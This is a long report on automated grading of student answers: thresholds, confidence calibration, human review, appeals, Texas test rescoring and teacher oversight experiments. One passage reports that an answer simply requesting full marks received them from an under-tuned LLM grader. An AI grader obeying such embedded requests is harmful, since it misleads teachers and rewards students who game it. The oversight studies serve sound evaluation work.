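The bottom row puts "counts them" and "adds up" side by side, so the student can see the difference without comparing two similar sentences. This works only if the row shows both the requirement and the quotation. A row with only "Describes what the code does: met" would hide the mistake as well as a tick does. The separate ticks in the roller coaster study had this weakness, and students seldom questioned the wrong ones.

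Some wrong answers would still get through. If the student writes "it counts the even numbers in list x and deletes them", every row is correct because no row quotes the words that contain the mistake. Another row could list the leftover words ("and deletes them") with the question "Is this true?"

The design also needs a grader that can judge each criterion separately, which an LLM can do but a word-pair classifier can't. The LLM may misquote the student, but a simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the answer. The program can't tell whether those words led the LLM to its verdict, but that hardly matters here because the student only has to judge whether the words satisfy the criterion.

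More detailed feedback also creates more chances for error. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, about 14% of reports with three criteria will contain at least one mistake. Students who notice these mistakes may trust the grader less, even if its overall marks are no less accurate.

Getting students to read the table at all is a larger obstacle. Li and colleagues cite a small usability study by Jordan (2012) in which six people answered science questions marked by a short-answer grader. One participant didn't notice that the grader had marked a wrong answer right, mainly because they ignored the detailed feedback.

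In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomised trial in a large undergraduate course, teaching assistants reviewed an AI's verdict on each rubric item before giving students feedback. They found it easy to correct the AI when it wrongly marked an item as missing, but harder to notice when it wrongly marked one as satisfied. Students know the subject less well than their teaching assistants, so they will probably find the second kind of error even harder to notice.

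In the same trial, the teaching assistants kept almost all of the AI's verdicts on some rubric items and overruled it more often on others, so the researchers propose displaying the agreement rate for each item. A student's page could also use these rates to direct attention, for example by marking the row in the table where teachers often overrule the AI.

Unlike a warning, detailed positive feedback may be useful even when the mark is correct. Li and colleagues note that it can confirm to students what they got right and why. A student who guessed "counts" would learn that the operation was essential to the answer.

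### Checklists and forums for disputed marks

Li and colleagues suggest a checklist for cases where a right answer is marked wrong. A student who disputes the mark would go through the criteria for a right answer and explain how their answer meets each one. The idea comes from their interviews, in which explaining an answer aloud seemed to protect students from the harm of being marked wrong by mistake.

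A checklist might have helped the interviewee who dropped the words "from list x" after such a mark. The item "Does your answer say what the input is?" would have shown the student that those words belonged in the answer, and the student could then have kept them and questioned the mark.

The checklist would take a minute or two, and only students who doubted a mark would need to use it. It would rarely catch wrong answers marked right, because students who are told they are right seldom have any doubts. Giving it to everyone would cover those answers, but students would also have to justify many answers that really were right.

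The closest evidence comes from courses that make students record how they use AI. Tao and colleagues describe a study by Alshehri and colleagues (2026) of a writing programme in which students logged which AI suggestions they accepted and why. The students' writing became more fluent, and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the logs were only one part of the programme, so they may not have caused the improvement.

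Li and colleagues also suggest a forum where students could discuss the grader's output with classmates, like the discussion pages that the language-learning app Duolingo had for machine-graded translations. A classmate can explain, in a way the grader does not, why an answer is too vague. But classmates can be wrong too, and students will mostly post marks that lost them credit, as probably happened on the Illinois course forum.

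A teacher could correct that imbalance by posting wrong answers the grader accepted and asking the class to find the mistake. Tao and colleagues planned their flawed suggestions partly for this purpose. After the writing exercise, students compared their decisions in class and discussed how to evaluate AI feedback. The researchers did not measure the effect of the discussion itself.

### Strong and weak students

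Strong students mainly need help noticing grading errors. In the Illinois experiment, they noticed fewer than weaker students did but learned more from the ones they noticed. Li and colleagues advise against asking everyone to study every positive mark. They would encourage it first among strong students and, if overconfidence turns out to be the cause of missed errors, among overconfident students. A system could identify overconfident students by asking for a confidence rating before each mark and comparing the ratings with teacher-checked answers.

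The interface could also show the criterion table only on questions where answers are often wrongly marked right. Suppose students take 20 seconds to read a table. In the invented class, one in ten answers marked right was wrong, so students would read for an average of 200 seconds for each error they had a chance to catch. On the harder question, where 40% of the answers marked right were wrong, the average would be 50 seconds. A teacher could check a sample of answers to each question to learn where the table is worth students' time.

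Evidence is mixed on what kind of feedback helps weaker students learn. Li and colleagues cite older research in which lower-performing students gained more from an explanation of why an answer was right or wrong than from being told only whether it was right. The language students in Lu and colleagues' study did no better with explanations, but those explanations did not refer to what the student had written. Open-ended chat may not help weaker students much, because, as Alsaiari and colleagues note, it favours students who already know what to ask.

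A criterion table could also help these students by showing which part of the answer was missing and what it should have said. It would not be enough for everyone. The Illinois interviewee who could make little sense of the example answers wanted to talk problems through with a tutor, "somebody who actually knows what they're doing".

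## Setting the pass threshold and sending doubtful answers to a person

Many automated graders estimate the probability that an answer is right and pass it if the estimate is high enough. Teachers can influence which mistakes a grader makes by changing this pass threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer wrong answers through but rejects more right ones. Teachers can also have a person mark the answers the grader is least sure about. In tests from 2026, this raised accuracy, but people had to mark anywhere from a sixth to almost nine-tenths of the answers. It also works only if the grader's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and on new questions it often doesn't.

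### Moving the threshold

The invented word-pair grader for the even-numbers question gave the two right answers probabilities of 0.85 and 0.33, and the two wrong ones 0.85 and 0.55. The table shows how its errors change with the threshold.

| Pass threshold | Wrong answers marked right | Right answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2 |

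Raising the threshold removes false positives and adds false negatives. No threshold marks all four answers correctly, because the grader gives one right answer and one wrong answer the same probability. Only a better grader could tell those two apart.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Call the grader's estimate that an answer is right p, the cost of a false positive cFP and the cost of a false negative cFN. If the grader marks the answer right, there is a chance of 1 − p that this is a false positive, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. If the grader marks it wrong, the expected cost is p × cFN. Marking it right is the cheaper choice, or at least no worse, when

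(1 − p) × cFP ≤ p × cFN

Adding p × cFP to both sides gives cFP ≤ p × (cFP + cFN), so the grader should mark the answer right when

p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

Suppose a teacher considers a false positive three times as bad as a false negative. The threshold is then 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. An answer with p = 0.6 is more likely right than wrong, but the grader should still mark it wrong, because the expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from passing it and only 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from failing it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

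### Adding a human check

Suppose a person can mark an answer correctly at a cost of 0.3, which is also an invented figure. Sending the answer to a person is worthwhile when an automatic pass and an automatic fail would each have an expected cost above 0.3.

| p | Cost of marking it right | Cost of marking it wrong | Cost of a human check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | mark wrong |
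| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | human check |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | human check |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.30 | mark right |

Marking an answer wrong has an expected cost of p, which exceeds the 0.3 cost of a check when p is above 0.3. Marking it right has an expected cost of 3 × (1 − p), which exceeds 0.3 when p is below 0.9. The grader should therefore send answers with p between 0.3 and 0.9 to a person, mark those above 0.9 right and mark those below 0.3 wrong. If a check cost more than 0.75, no answer would be worth checking, because even at p = 0.75, the most doubtful point, either automatic mark has an expected cost of 0.75.

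If the person checking misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the range worth checking narrows to between about 0.41 and 0.88. On homework, checking has the further drawback of making the student wait for a mark. A page could instead withhold the verdict on doubtful answers and show only the example answers, though nobody seems to have tested this with a short-answer grader.

### Which error costs more

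Li and colleagues would reduce false positives first in practice work where the aim is mastery. They add that teachers can accept more false negatives there, since students tolerate them better when little is at stake. The instructors of the Illinois course had chosen differently because students' unhappiness about false negatives was easier to see than the harm from false positives. Li and colleagues write that the instructors chose "the opposite – to reduce FPs", but "FPs" is presumably a slip for false negatives, since Hsu and colleagues reported that the teacher had also made the grader lenient in an earlier term.

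The instructors' choice makes more sense when marks count, because a false negative then denies the student credit and is likely to bring a complaint. If the weights on the two errors are reversed, to 1 for a false positive and 3 for a false negative, the threshold falls to 0.25 and answers with p between 0.1 and 0.7 are worth a human check. The same grader could therefore use different thresholds for homework and exams.

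The Illinois experiment does not settle the ratio, even for homework. If errors are weighed only by how much they lower the chance of a right answer on the later question, the survey and the interviews give different thresholds. In the survey, a false positive lowered that chance by 21 percentage points and a false negative by 31, which gives a threshold of 0.40. In the interviews, the drops were about 12 and 5 points, which gives 0.68. The case for a strict threshold therefore rests partly on the researchers' judgement that a misconception is worse than a vaguely worded answer. They encourage teachers with other priorities, such as students' curiosity and motivation, to measure the effects of each kind of error.

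### Estimating an LLM's confidence

Unlike a word-pair classifier or a fine-tuned BERT, an LLM that follows a prompt just writes a verdict, so researchers have to get a confidence score in another way. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, compared three methods:

- Asking the model: the prompt requests a confidence rating from 1 to 10 along with the verdict, and a program converts it to a scale from 0 to 1.
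- Reading the token probabilities: a program looks up the probabilities that the LLM gave to possible next pieces of text (tokens) and adds up those for the different ways of writing the verdict, such as "yes" and "Yes".
- Repeated marking: the model marks the answer five times with some randomness, and the confidence score is the share of runs that agree with the majority. This costs five times as much, and with five runs the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

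These scores estimate the chance that the mark is correct, whether the mark is "right" or "wrong". A "wrong" mark with 90% confidence therefore corresponds to a p of 0.1 for the answer.

A common way to test calibration is to group marks with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its marks that are correct. If a group's average confidence is 95% but only 80% of its marks are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap over all groups, weighted by their size.

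*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, May 2026) compared versions of the same three methods and ranked them differently.

| Method | Average gap, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Average gap, Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 17 points | 5 points |
| Token probabilities | 24 points | 10 points |
| Repeated marking | 23 points | 3 points |

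The main reason is probably that Cong and colleagues first adjusted every score using marked answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw scores. Such an adjustment can correct a method that is consistently too confident. The tests also used different models. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on three collections of science answers, and Cong and colleagues tested one, gpt-oss-20b, on part of one of those collections.

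A well-calibrated grader can still fail to show which answers are doubtful. For example, a grader that is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every mark the same confidence score. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also measured how often a correct mark had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, this happened about two-thirds of the time when the model rated its own confidence, compared with half the time for random scores.

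### Combining several signals

Cong and colleagues got better results by adding a measure of how ambiguous an answer is. They took 10% of the 4,562 answers, with their human marks, and had a program group those with similar meanings. A new answer was probably easy to mark if it was close to a group in which almost every answer had the same mark, and doubtful if that group contained many right and many wrong answers. They then trained a statistical model to estimate p from this measure, the three confidence scores and the length of the answer.

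Without any human checks, 70.4% of the marks were correct. When the 40% of answers with the least certain marks went to a person, about 90% of the remaining marks were correct. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of marks was 10 points for the combined score and 22 to 28 points for the three methods separately. The roughly 450 marked answers came from the same set of questions as the test answers, so the result applies best to a teacher who has already marked some answers to each question.

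### CHiLLER, a system for one course

The paper *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2027) describes a grader, built at Stockholm University, that sends doubtful answers to the teacher. The researchers tested it on an exam in a master's course on data mining. They fine-tuned a small open-weight LLM on answers from earlier years and then on teacher-marked answers from the 2025 exam. The grader calculates a probability for every possible mark, gives the most probable one, and uses that probability as its confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, the teacher sees the answer, the suggested mark and the words that influenced it most.

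The researchers tested the system on 180 more answers from the same exam. On 12 of them, its score differed from the teacher's by at least two marks, which the researchers counted as a large error.

| Confidence needed to skip the teacher | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Remaining marks identical to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 12 | 74.4% |
| 0.45 | 19 (11%) | 8 of 12 | 78.9% |
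| 0.50 | 29 (16%) | 9 of 12 | 82.1% |
| 0.60 | 53 (29%) | 11 of 12 | 86.6% |

At the system's normal threshold of 0.50, the teacher reads 16% of the answers and catches three-quarters of the large errors. Most smaller errors go unchecked. Judging by the table, 46 of the 180 marks differed from the teacher's by at least one mark, and only 19 of those were among the 29 answers sent for checking. Raising the threshold to 0.60 gives the teacher 24 more answers to read and catches two more large errors.

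The 16% also excludes the work of preparing the grader. Fine-tuning and calibration used the teacher's marks on 796 of the exam's 976 answers, so the system could save very little marking on that exam. It would save more in a much larger class, or if the teacher reused the questions.

### How much marking is left

The table applies the results of the three tests to the homework sheet with 6,000 answers, which would take 50 hours to mark by hand. It excludes the marking needed for calibration.

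| Test | Answers sent to a person | Correct marks among the rest | Marking time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiLLER, threshold of 0.50 | 16% | 82% | 8 hours |
| Cong and colleagues, combined score | 40% | 90% | 20 hours |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, best results | 80–89% | 95% | 40–44 hours |

The table shows how quickly the savings shrink as the required accuracy rises. A course that wanted 95% of its automatic marks to be correct would have saved at most 10 hours with the models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, which are weaker than the best current ones. The table does not rank the systems, because the tests used different questions and marking scales.

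A stronger model helped on a handwritten thermodynamics exam in Zurich. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mark 252 students' papers and flag any part that a person should review, for example because the writing was illegible or there were two conflicting final answers. Without the flagged parts, 62.8% of the marking decisions remained. For these, the teaching assistants' totals accounted for 98% of the variation in the model's totals, compared with 94% for the whole exam. The model chose what to flag, so a teacher could not adjust how cautious it was.

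### Confident errors

No threshold can catch a wrong mark that has a high confidence score. In the test by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of marks, although about a quarter of all marks were wrong. Even if every mark from a split vote was wrong, about one in six unanimous marks would have been wrong too.

Repeated marking misses mistakes that the grader makes every time. Kortemeyer describes an earlier attempt to grade the Zurich exam in which software turned the handwriting and diagrams into text, which GPT-4 then marked ten times. If the text misdescribed a diagram, all ten runs could make the same mistake. Keeping only the papers with stable marks raised the variation shared by GPT-4's totals and the human totals only from 46% to 49%.

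Another way to find doubtful marks is to compare each mark with a statistical prediction. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025) predicted each of GPT-5's marks from the student's other marks and the difficulty of the item, and sent marks far from the prediction to a person. With a loose limit on the distance from the prediction, the software kept 81% of the marks, and the human totals accounted for 89% of the variation in its totals, compared with 85% before any checks.

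This method misses right answers from weak students that the software marks wrong, because a low mark looks normal for those students and nobody checks it. The researchers also tried a stricter version that sent every answer without credit to a person, partly because earlier studies had found AI graders more likely to reject right work than to accept wrong work. Agreement rose to 95%, but people had to mark about 70% of the items. The stricter version would suit an exam where the main worry is right answers marked wrong. It doesn't catch wrong answers that get credit, which were the more common error when Levine and colleagues tested Gemini on handwritten mathematics.

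Students can also exploit a confident grader. Raikote and colleagues tested an answer that only asked for full marks, and a version of their grader with too little fine-tuning gave it full marks with maximum confidence. Confidence labels can also mislead teachers. In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) found that teachers who saw a "high confidence" label and a step-by-step explanation corrected only 57% of the wrong marks they viewed.

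### New questions

Confidence scores that are realistic for one set of questions may be wrong for the next. When the Stockholm team calibrated CHiLLER on earlier years' exams, it was overconfident on the 2025 exam. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper on an earlier version of the system, reports that before calibration, fine-tuned models could have confidence scores near 0.99 even on wrong marks.

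The team's correction, called temperature scaling, divides the model's internal score for each possible mark by a number T before turning the scores into probabilities. (This is separate from the temperature setting that controls an LLM's randomness.) With two possible marks and T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes about 91%. The mark does not change. A program tries many values of T on teacher-marked answers and keeps the one with the smallest calibration error.

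The best T was 1.82 for a collection of engineering answers, which lowered the model's confidence, and 0.34 for the data mining course, which raised it. Using either value on the other set of answers would have made the confidence scores worse.

The hardest test used primary-school science questions that the grader had not seen in training. The researchers divided the answers into batches and fine-tuned the grader after each one, using the correct marks for the answers it had been unsure of. On the next three batches, the grader kept between 36% and 48% of the answers to mark itself. Weighted kappa on those answers was 0.76, 0.41 and 0.72, below the 0.80 that the researchers treat as expert level. In the second of these batches, kappa was 0.41 on the answers it kept and 0.33 on those it would have sent to a person, so its confidence barely separated reliable marks from unreliable ones.

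A change in difficulty alone can make a grader's confidence inaccurate. In the invented class, "right" marks were correct 90% of the time on the first question but only 60% of the time on the harder one. A grader calibrated on the first question would give "right" marks 90% confidence on both. With the invented costs of 3 and 1, each "right" mark on the harder question would have an expected cost of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, four times the cost of having a person mark the answer.

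A teacher can test for this by marking a random sample of the answers that the grader would pass without a check. With the same costs, passing such answers unchecked is worthwhile only if no more than 10% are wrong. If the teacher marks 30 and finds none wrong, the true share of wrong answers is probably below 10%. The teacher has to repeat this for each new question.

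## Second attempts, appeals and teacher checks

When an automated grader makes mistakes, a course can let students answer again or appeal, or have a teacher check the marks. These safeguards mostly help students whose right answers were rejected, and do much less about wrong answers that were accepted. On an Illinois midterm, allowing three attempts at a question eventually gave credit to every student whose first answer the grader had wrongly rejected, but it also more than doubled the share of students who got credit without writing a right answer. Nearly all the students who appealed were wrong. In Texas, requests to rescore state tests tripled in a year and rescoring raised over 13,300 scores, though these figures don't show whether the computer marks worse than people do. Teachers who review marks don't reliably correct them either. In an experiment in Greece, they left roughly half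 of an obvious error in place.

### Three attempts at an exam question

Azad and colleagues put an Explain in Plain English question on a computer-based midterm in autumn 2019, as one of 24 questions. They expected unrest if students lost credit unfairly, so they tried to reduce the number of correct answers marked wrong, even if that meant marking more wrong answers as correct and grading some answers by hand.

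The first safeguard let students submit up to three answers for full credit. After each one, the page showed only whether the grader had accepted it. The example answers appeared once a student had passed or used all three attempts. The second safeguard was an appeal. Students who still thought they were right after seeing the example answers could ask for a person to mark their answer.

The grader marked 89% of the 1,140 responses correctly. But a student with several attempts needs only one accepted answer to get credit. The table shows the share of students who had credit after one attempt and after three.

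| | After one attempt | After three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had written a right answer | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Students who had not | 14.9% | 32.9% |

The course had about 600 students, so these rates imply that roughly 135 more of them got credit because of the extra attempts. About 15 of the 135 had been right the first time, about 80 first wrote a wrong answer and then a right one, and the other 40 never wrote a right answer.

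Every student whose correct first answer the grader rejected eventually got credit, 73% on the second attempt and the rest on the third. A few got credit for a new, wrong answer that the grader accepted.

Azad and colleagues hoped that students would use the extra attempts to express a right answer more clearly. Of the students whose rejected answer was right, 57% reworded it, compared with 42% of those whose rejected answer was wrong. Students with a wrong answer had more success when they changed its meaning, though Azad and colleagues describe many of these new answers as "shots in the dark".

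Each guess is a new chance of a false positive. If every wrong answer has a 14.9% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.851³, or 38%. The actual figure was a little lower, at 32.9%, perhaps because students' later guesses often resembled the one just rejected.

The course could have helped the same students by lowering the pass threshold. Azad and colleagues calculated the results for students' first answers at every possible threshold. For any given share of right answers accepted, a lower threshold let through fewer wrong answers than extra attempts did. A lower threshold makes a half-right first answer more likely to pass, while extra attempts let students who don't know the answer keep trying.

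Azad and colleagues would probably allow two attempts if they allowed several again, and take off 10% to 30% of the credit for a pass on the second. They reason that a student who keeps changing the answer has a weaker grasp of the code than one who only rewords it. But the grader can't tell which first answers it wrongly rejected, so students who were right the first time would also lose credit unless a person checked their first answer.

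### Appeals on the same exam

After three attempts, 203 students still had no credit, and about a third of them appealed.

| | Students | Students who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 69 | 4 (5.8%) |
| Did not appeal | 134 | 3 (2.2%) |

The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. If the 69 had been picked at random from the 203, two or three of them would have been right, and four were. Azad and colleagues conclude that students couldn't reliably tell when the grader had misjudged them, even when they could see the example answers.

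One reason is that few refusals were mistaken. Only 7 of the 203 students had written a right answer, so a student who appealed on a hunch was very likely to be wrong. Students in the same course a term later thought that nearly half of all "wrong" marks were mistakes, which would give them good reason to appeal.

Azad and colleagues note that appeals might work better on an exam with one attempt, where more false negatives remain. Their figures suggest the improvement would be small. After the first attempt, the grader had marked about 340 students wrong, and only about 15 of them had correct answers, so most appeals would still have failed.

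Appeals also reward students for insisting. The seven students who were right had equally good claims, but only four would have got their credit if the researchers had acted on appeals alone. Azad and colleagues call this inequitable because it favours "noisier" students. Confidence, free time and experience of arguing with teachers all make a student more likely to appeal, but they don't improve the answer.

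A teacher who is willing to answer 69 appeals could instead mark all 203 refused answers. At half a minute each, the extra 134 answers would take a little over an hour, and the teacher would find all seven mistakes. When a grader refuses many more answers, marking them all takes much longer, and it makes sense to check only those the grader was least confident about.

Neither method finds wrong answers that the grader accepted. The exam's figures imply that about 95 of the roughly 400 students who got credit had never written a right answer, compared with seven students who were wrongly refused it. Most of the 95 probably didn't know about the mistake, and any who noticed it in the example answers would have lost credit by reporting it. To find these errors, the teacher would have to mark some of the accepted answers. At this rate, a random sample of 30 would contain about seven wrong ones.

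This also means a teacher can't judge a grader by its appeals. The grader on this exam was far too lenient, but four successful appeals among 600 students would have made it look nearly perfect and, if anything, slightly too strict.

### How accurate students thought the grading was

In the week after the exam, Azad and colleagues asked students how accurate they thought the grading was for four kinds of question, from 1 ("Very Unreliable") to 5 ("Very Accurate"). One kind asked for explanations. The software marked the other three by fixed rules: multiple-choice and true/false questions, one-line answers, and longer programs. Students rated the grading of their explanations lowest, about half a standard deviation below that of the longer programs, which were next lowest. A gap of that size is usually considered medium.

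Azad and colleagues were surprised that the gap was so small, because they saw a grader that misjudges one answer in nine as fundamentally different from one that follows fixed rules. Students rated even the fixed-rule graders only about 4 out of 5.

Being misjudged by the grader made no detectable difference to a student's rating of its accuracy. Students who scored better on one kind of question had a slight tendency to rate the grading of those questions as more accurate (the average correlation was 0.22). Students seem to have judged the grader partly by whether it gave them credit.

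Azad and colleagues saw no obvious discontent and consider the appeals good for morale. Appeals may therefore work for a course that mainly wants to keep students content. The lack of obvious discontent is weak evidence that the marks were accurate, because about 95 students had reason to be pleased with grading errors in their favour.

### Rescoring requests in Texas

Texas runs appeals on a much larger scale. Its pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which include short written answers and essays. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), software trained on human-marked answers gives every English-language answer its first score. At least a quarter of the answers in each subject and grade then go to a trained person. People also mark unusual answers and those the software scores with low confidence,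 which are often on the border between two scores. If a person marks an answer, the pupil receives that mark.

In Texas, a school district can ask for a person to mark an answer again if the district or a parent doubts the score. Requests for written answers on the state's reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Menchaca (2026) in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, a Texas Tribune report. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before. Computers had given 58% of those scores and people the other 42%.

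The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) describes a high school that sent in 59 tests for rescoring in 2025 and got 22 back with higher scores. Seven pupils went from failing their English test to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team.

The state argues that corrections are a tiny share of the total. More than 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, and fewer than 0.5% of their written answers had their scores changed, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), a longer version of the Tribune's story. Neither that figure nor the share of requests that succeeded, about 21%, can serve as an error rate, because nobody requested rescoring of most answers and districts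 choose which tests to send.

Schools have good reason to choose carefully which tests to send for rescoring. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* sets a $50 fee for every request that doesn't raise the score. In 2026, those fees would have totaled about $2.5 million. An agency official told a district that schools usually send only tests with a reasonable chance of a higher score. Some also look for pupils just below a pass or another performance level. One district sent in tests from pupils who were two points short, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Tribune's reporting, *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

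Scores can also only go up, because a pupil keeps the original mark if the second marker gives a lower one. Two human markers often differ by a point, and when they do, the second mark is higher roughly half of the time. A rescoring system that ignores every lower mark would raise some scores even if the first marker had done nothing wrong. Because lower marks are ignored, the Texas figures contain no false positives (answers first marked too high).

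### What the Texas figures say about the computer

The computer gave 58% of the corrected scores, but it also scores most written answers. In 2025, The Dallas Morning News put its share at roughly three-quarters. If computers and people were equally likely to give a score that a second marker would raise, and districts sent in answers at random, about 75% of the corrections should have been to computer scores.

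The Tribune's figures don't include how many of the disputed tests the computer had marked, so it is unclear whether it did better or worse than people. If it had marked three-quarters of them, 16% of its disputed scores would have gone up, compared with 35% of the human ones. If it had marked only half, the figures would be 24% and 17%, and the computer would look worse.

Even the missing number wouldn't settle the question, because people and the computer mark different kinds of answers. The state sends people the borderline and unusual ones, on which any two markers are more likely to disagree. A fair comparison would need a random sample of answers marked independently by both. The state's routine human marking could supply that sample if the state analysed the randomly picked answers separately from those that were difficult for the software to score.

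In 2025, scores rose on 85% of about 450 disputed third-grade tests in Dallas, and nearly 40% went up by 4 points or more on a 10-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of disputed third-grade tests went up, compared with 28% of disputed tests in all grades by late July. Districts had the same reasons in every grade to be selective about which tests they disputed, so selection doesn't easily explain the difference. Something seems to have gone wrong with the marking of third-grade essays, but the figures don't show whether the software, the human markers or the scoring rules were responsible.

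A group of districts challenged computer marking in court, partly because a high share of scores went up on rescoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister rejected that argument in July 2025, writing that rescoring can reveal whether the automated system and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". His point holds for a single essay but is weaker for a pattern such as the third-grade scores, because ordinary disagreement between markers rarely reaches 4 points out of 10.

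The growth in rescoring requests is only weak evidence that marking got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told the Tribune that superintendents had heard about rescoring from one another and from the media. The success rate also fell, from about 28% in 2025 to about 21% in 2026, as one would expect if districts had started sending in less promising cases.

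### Reviews that nobody has to request

The fee raises the same problem that Azad and colleagues saw in their appeals. The principal of the Dallas high school, where most pupils come from low-income families, doubted that parents would risk $50 on a rescore. His pupils got their new scores because the district was willing to pay. A pupil with the same essay in a district unwilling to risk the fee would have kept the lower score.

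Texas has since begun re-marking some essays without waiting for a request. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, people now re-mark the essays of pupils who are one point short of the next level in reading and writing. The practice started with the December 2025 high school tests, and the law requires it from the 2027–28 school year. Pupils one point above the line get no such check, so undeserved passes still go unnoticed.

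*11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes a state review in the summer of 2026 in which subject experts rechecked questions that ask pupils to type a number, a word or a phrase. About 27,200 pupils received extra credit, or 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million tests reviewed, which is twice the number of scores raised through requests. The agency's automated scoring engine, which handles only longer answers, had marked none of these answers. The review found thousands of marking errors in even the shortest written answers, without anyone having to appeal.

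### Teachers who see a wrong mark

Schools often answer worries about automated marks by promising that a teacher will check them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well this works in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a preregistered study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too generous for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved 2.

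The researchers also randomly labelled the mark as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the table shows how far it was from the fair mark on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Distance if labelled as a colleague's | Distance if labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
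| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. After the researchers adjusted for subject, region and teachers' backgrounds, the AI label left teachers 0.30 points (22%) further from the fair mark. The label made no significant difference for the generous mark, but that estimate is imprecise. The AI label could have left teachers anywhere from about 0.6 points closer to the fair mark to about 0.4 points further from it.

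The size of the remaining errors matters more than the label. The list gave teachers everything they needed to work out the fair mark, yet they left about half of the harsh error in place. They left about 60% of the generous error, whoever had supposedly made it. Teachers may have been reluctant to give a pupil 2 out of 10, so the experiment doesn't prove that people are worse at spotting generous marks than harsh ones. But it suggests that a quick review by a teacher is unlikely to remove most false positives.

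All the teachers saw a suggested mark, so the experiment also can't show how much better they would have done without one. An article on the British higher education policy website Wonkhe, *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), argues that the suggested mark becomes the default and that disagreeing with it takes extra work. It cites Ofqual's working paper on AI marking, which warns of this "anchoring effect" and notes that a person who marks in parallel, without seeing the software's mark, avoids it. The working paper also notes that a person who properly reviews every answer saves no time.

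When the AI mark was harsh, the label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain because some of the ranges of plausible values overlap, but they suggest that a school's most enthusiastic AI users may not be its most careful reviewers. Teachers who rated the source of the mark as more capable also corrected less of the harsh error. They gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly be justifications for the marks rather than reasons for them.

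The setting was artificial, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real classroom. Each teacher marked a single exercise from an invented pupil, with no explanation of the suggested mark and no information on how often the AI was right. A teacher checking 100 real answers wouldn't have a list of which parts were correct and would be more tired, but would know the pupils and be responsible for the result. The difference between the labels was about a fifth of a point before adjustment, which would rarely change a grade on its own.

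Explanations might help teachers reject wrong marks, but they might also make the marks more persuasive, as explanations labelled "high confidence" seem to have done for teachers in an earlier test. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a follow-up to find out, in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*. They planned to compare about 1,500 teachers who would see no suggestion, a suggested mark, or a suggested mark with a brief reason. Some suggestions would be wrong. They have not posted results. One of the researchers told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

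### Teaching assistants who edit AI comments

Checking can work better when the software helps a person mark and leaves the decision to them. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes a trial of this approach in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. FeedbackWriter, a system that used GPT-4o, went through each essay one rubric item at a time. It highlighted the sentences that seemed relevant, assessed whether they met the item and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant saw all of this next to the essay, but the box for the student's comment started empty. Assistants could insert the AI's draft, edit it, choose a comment from an earlier term or write their own.

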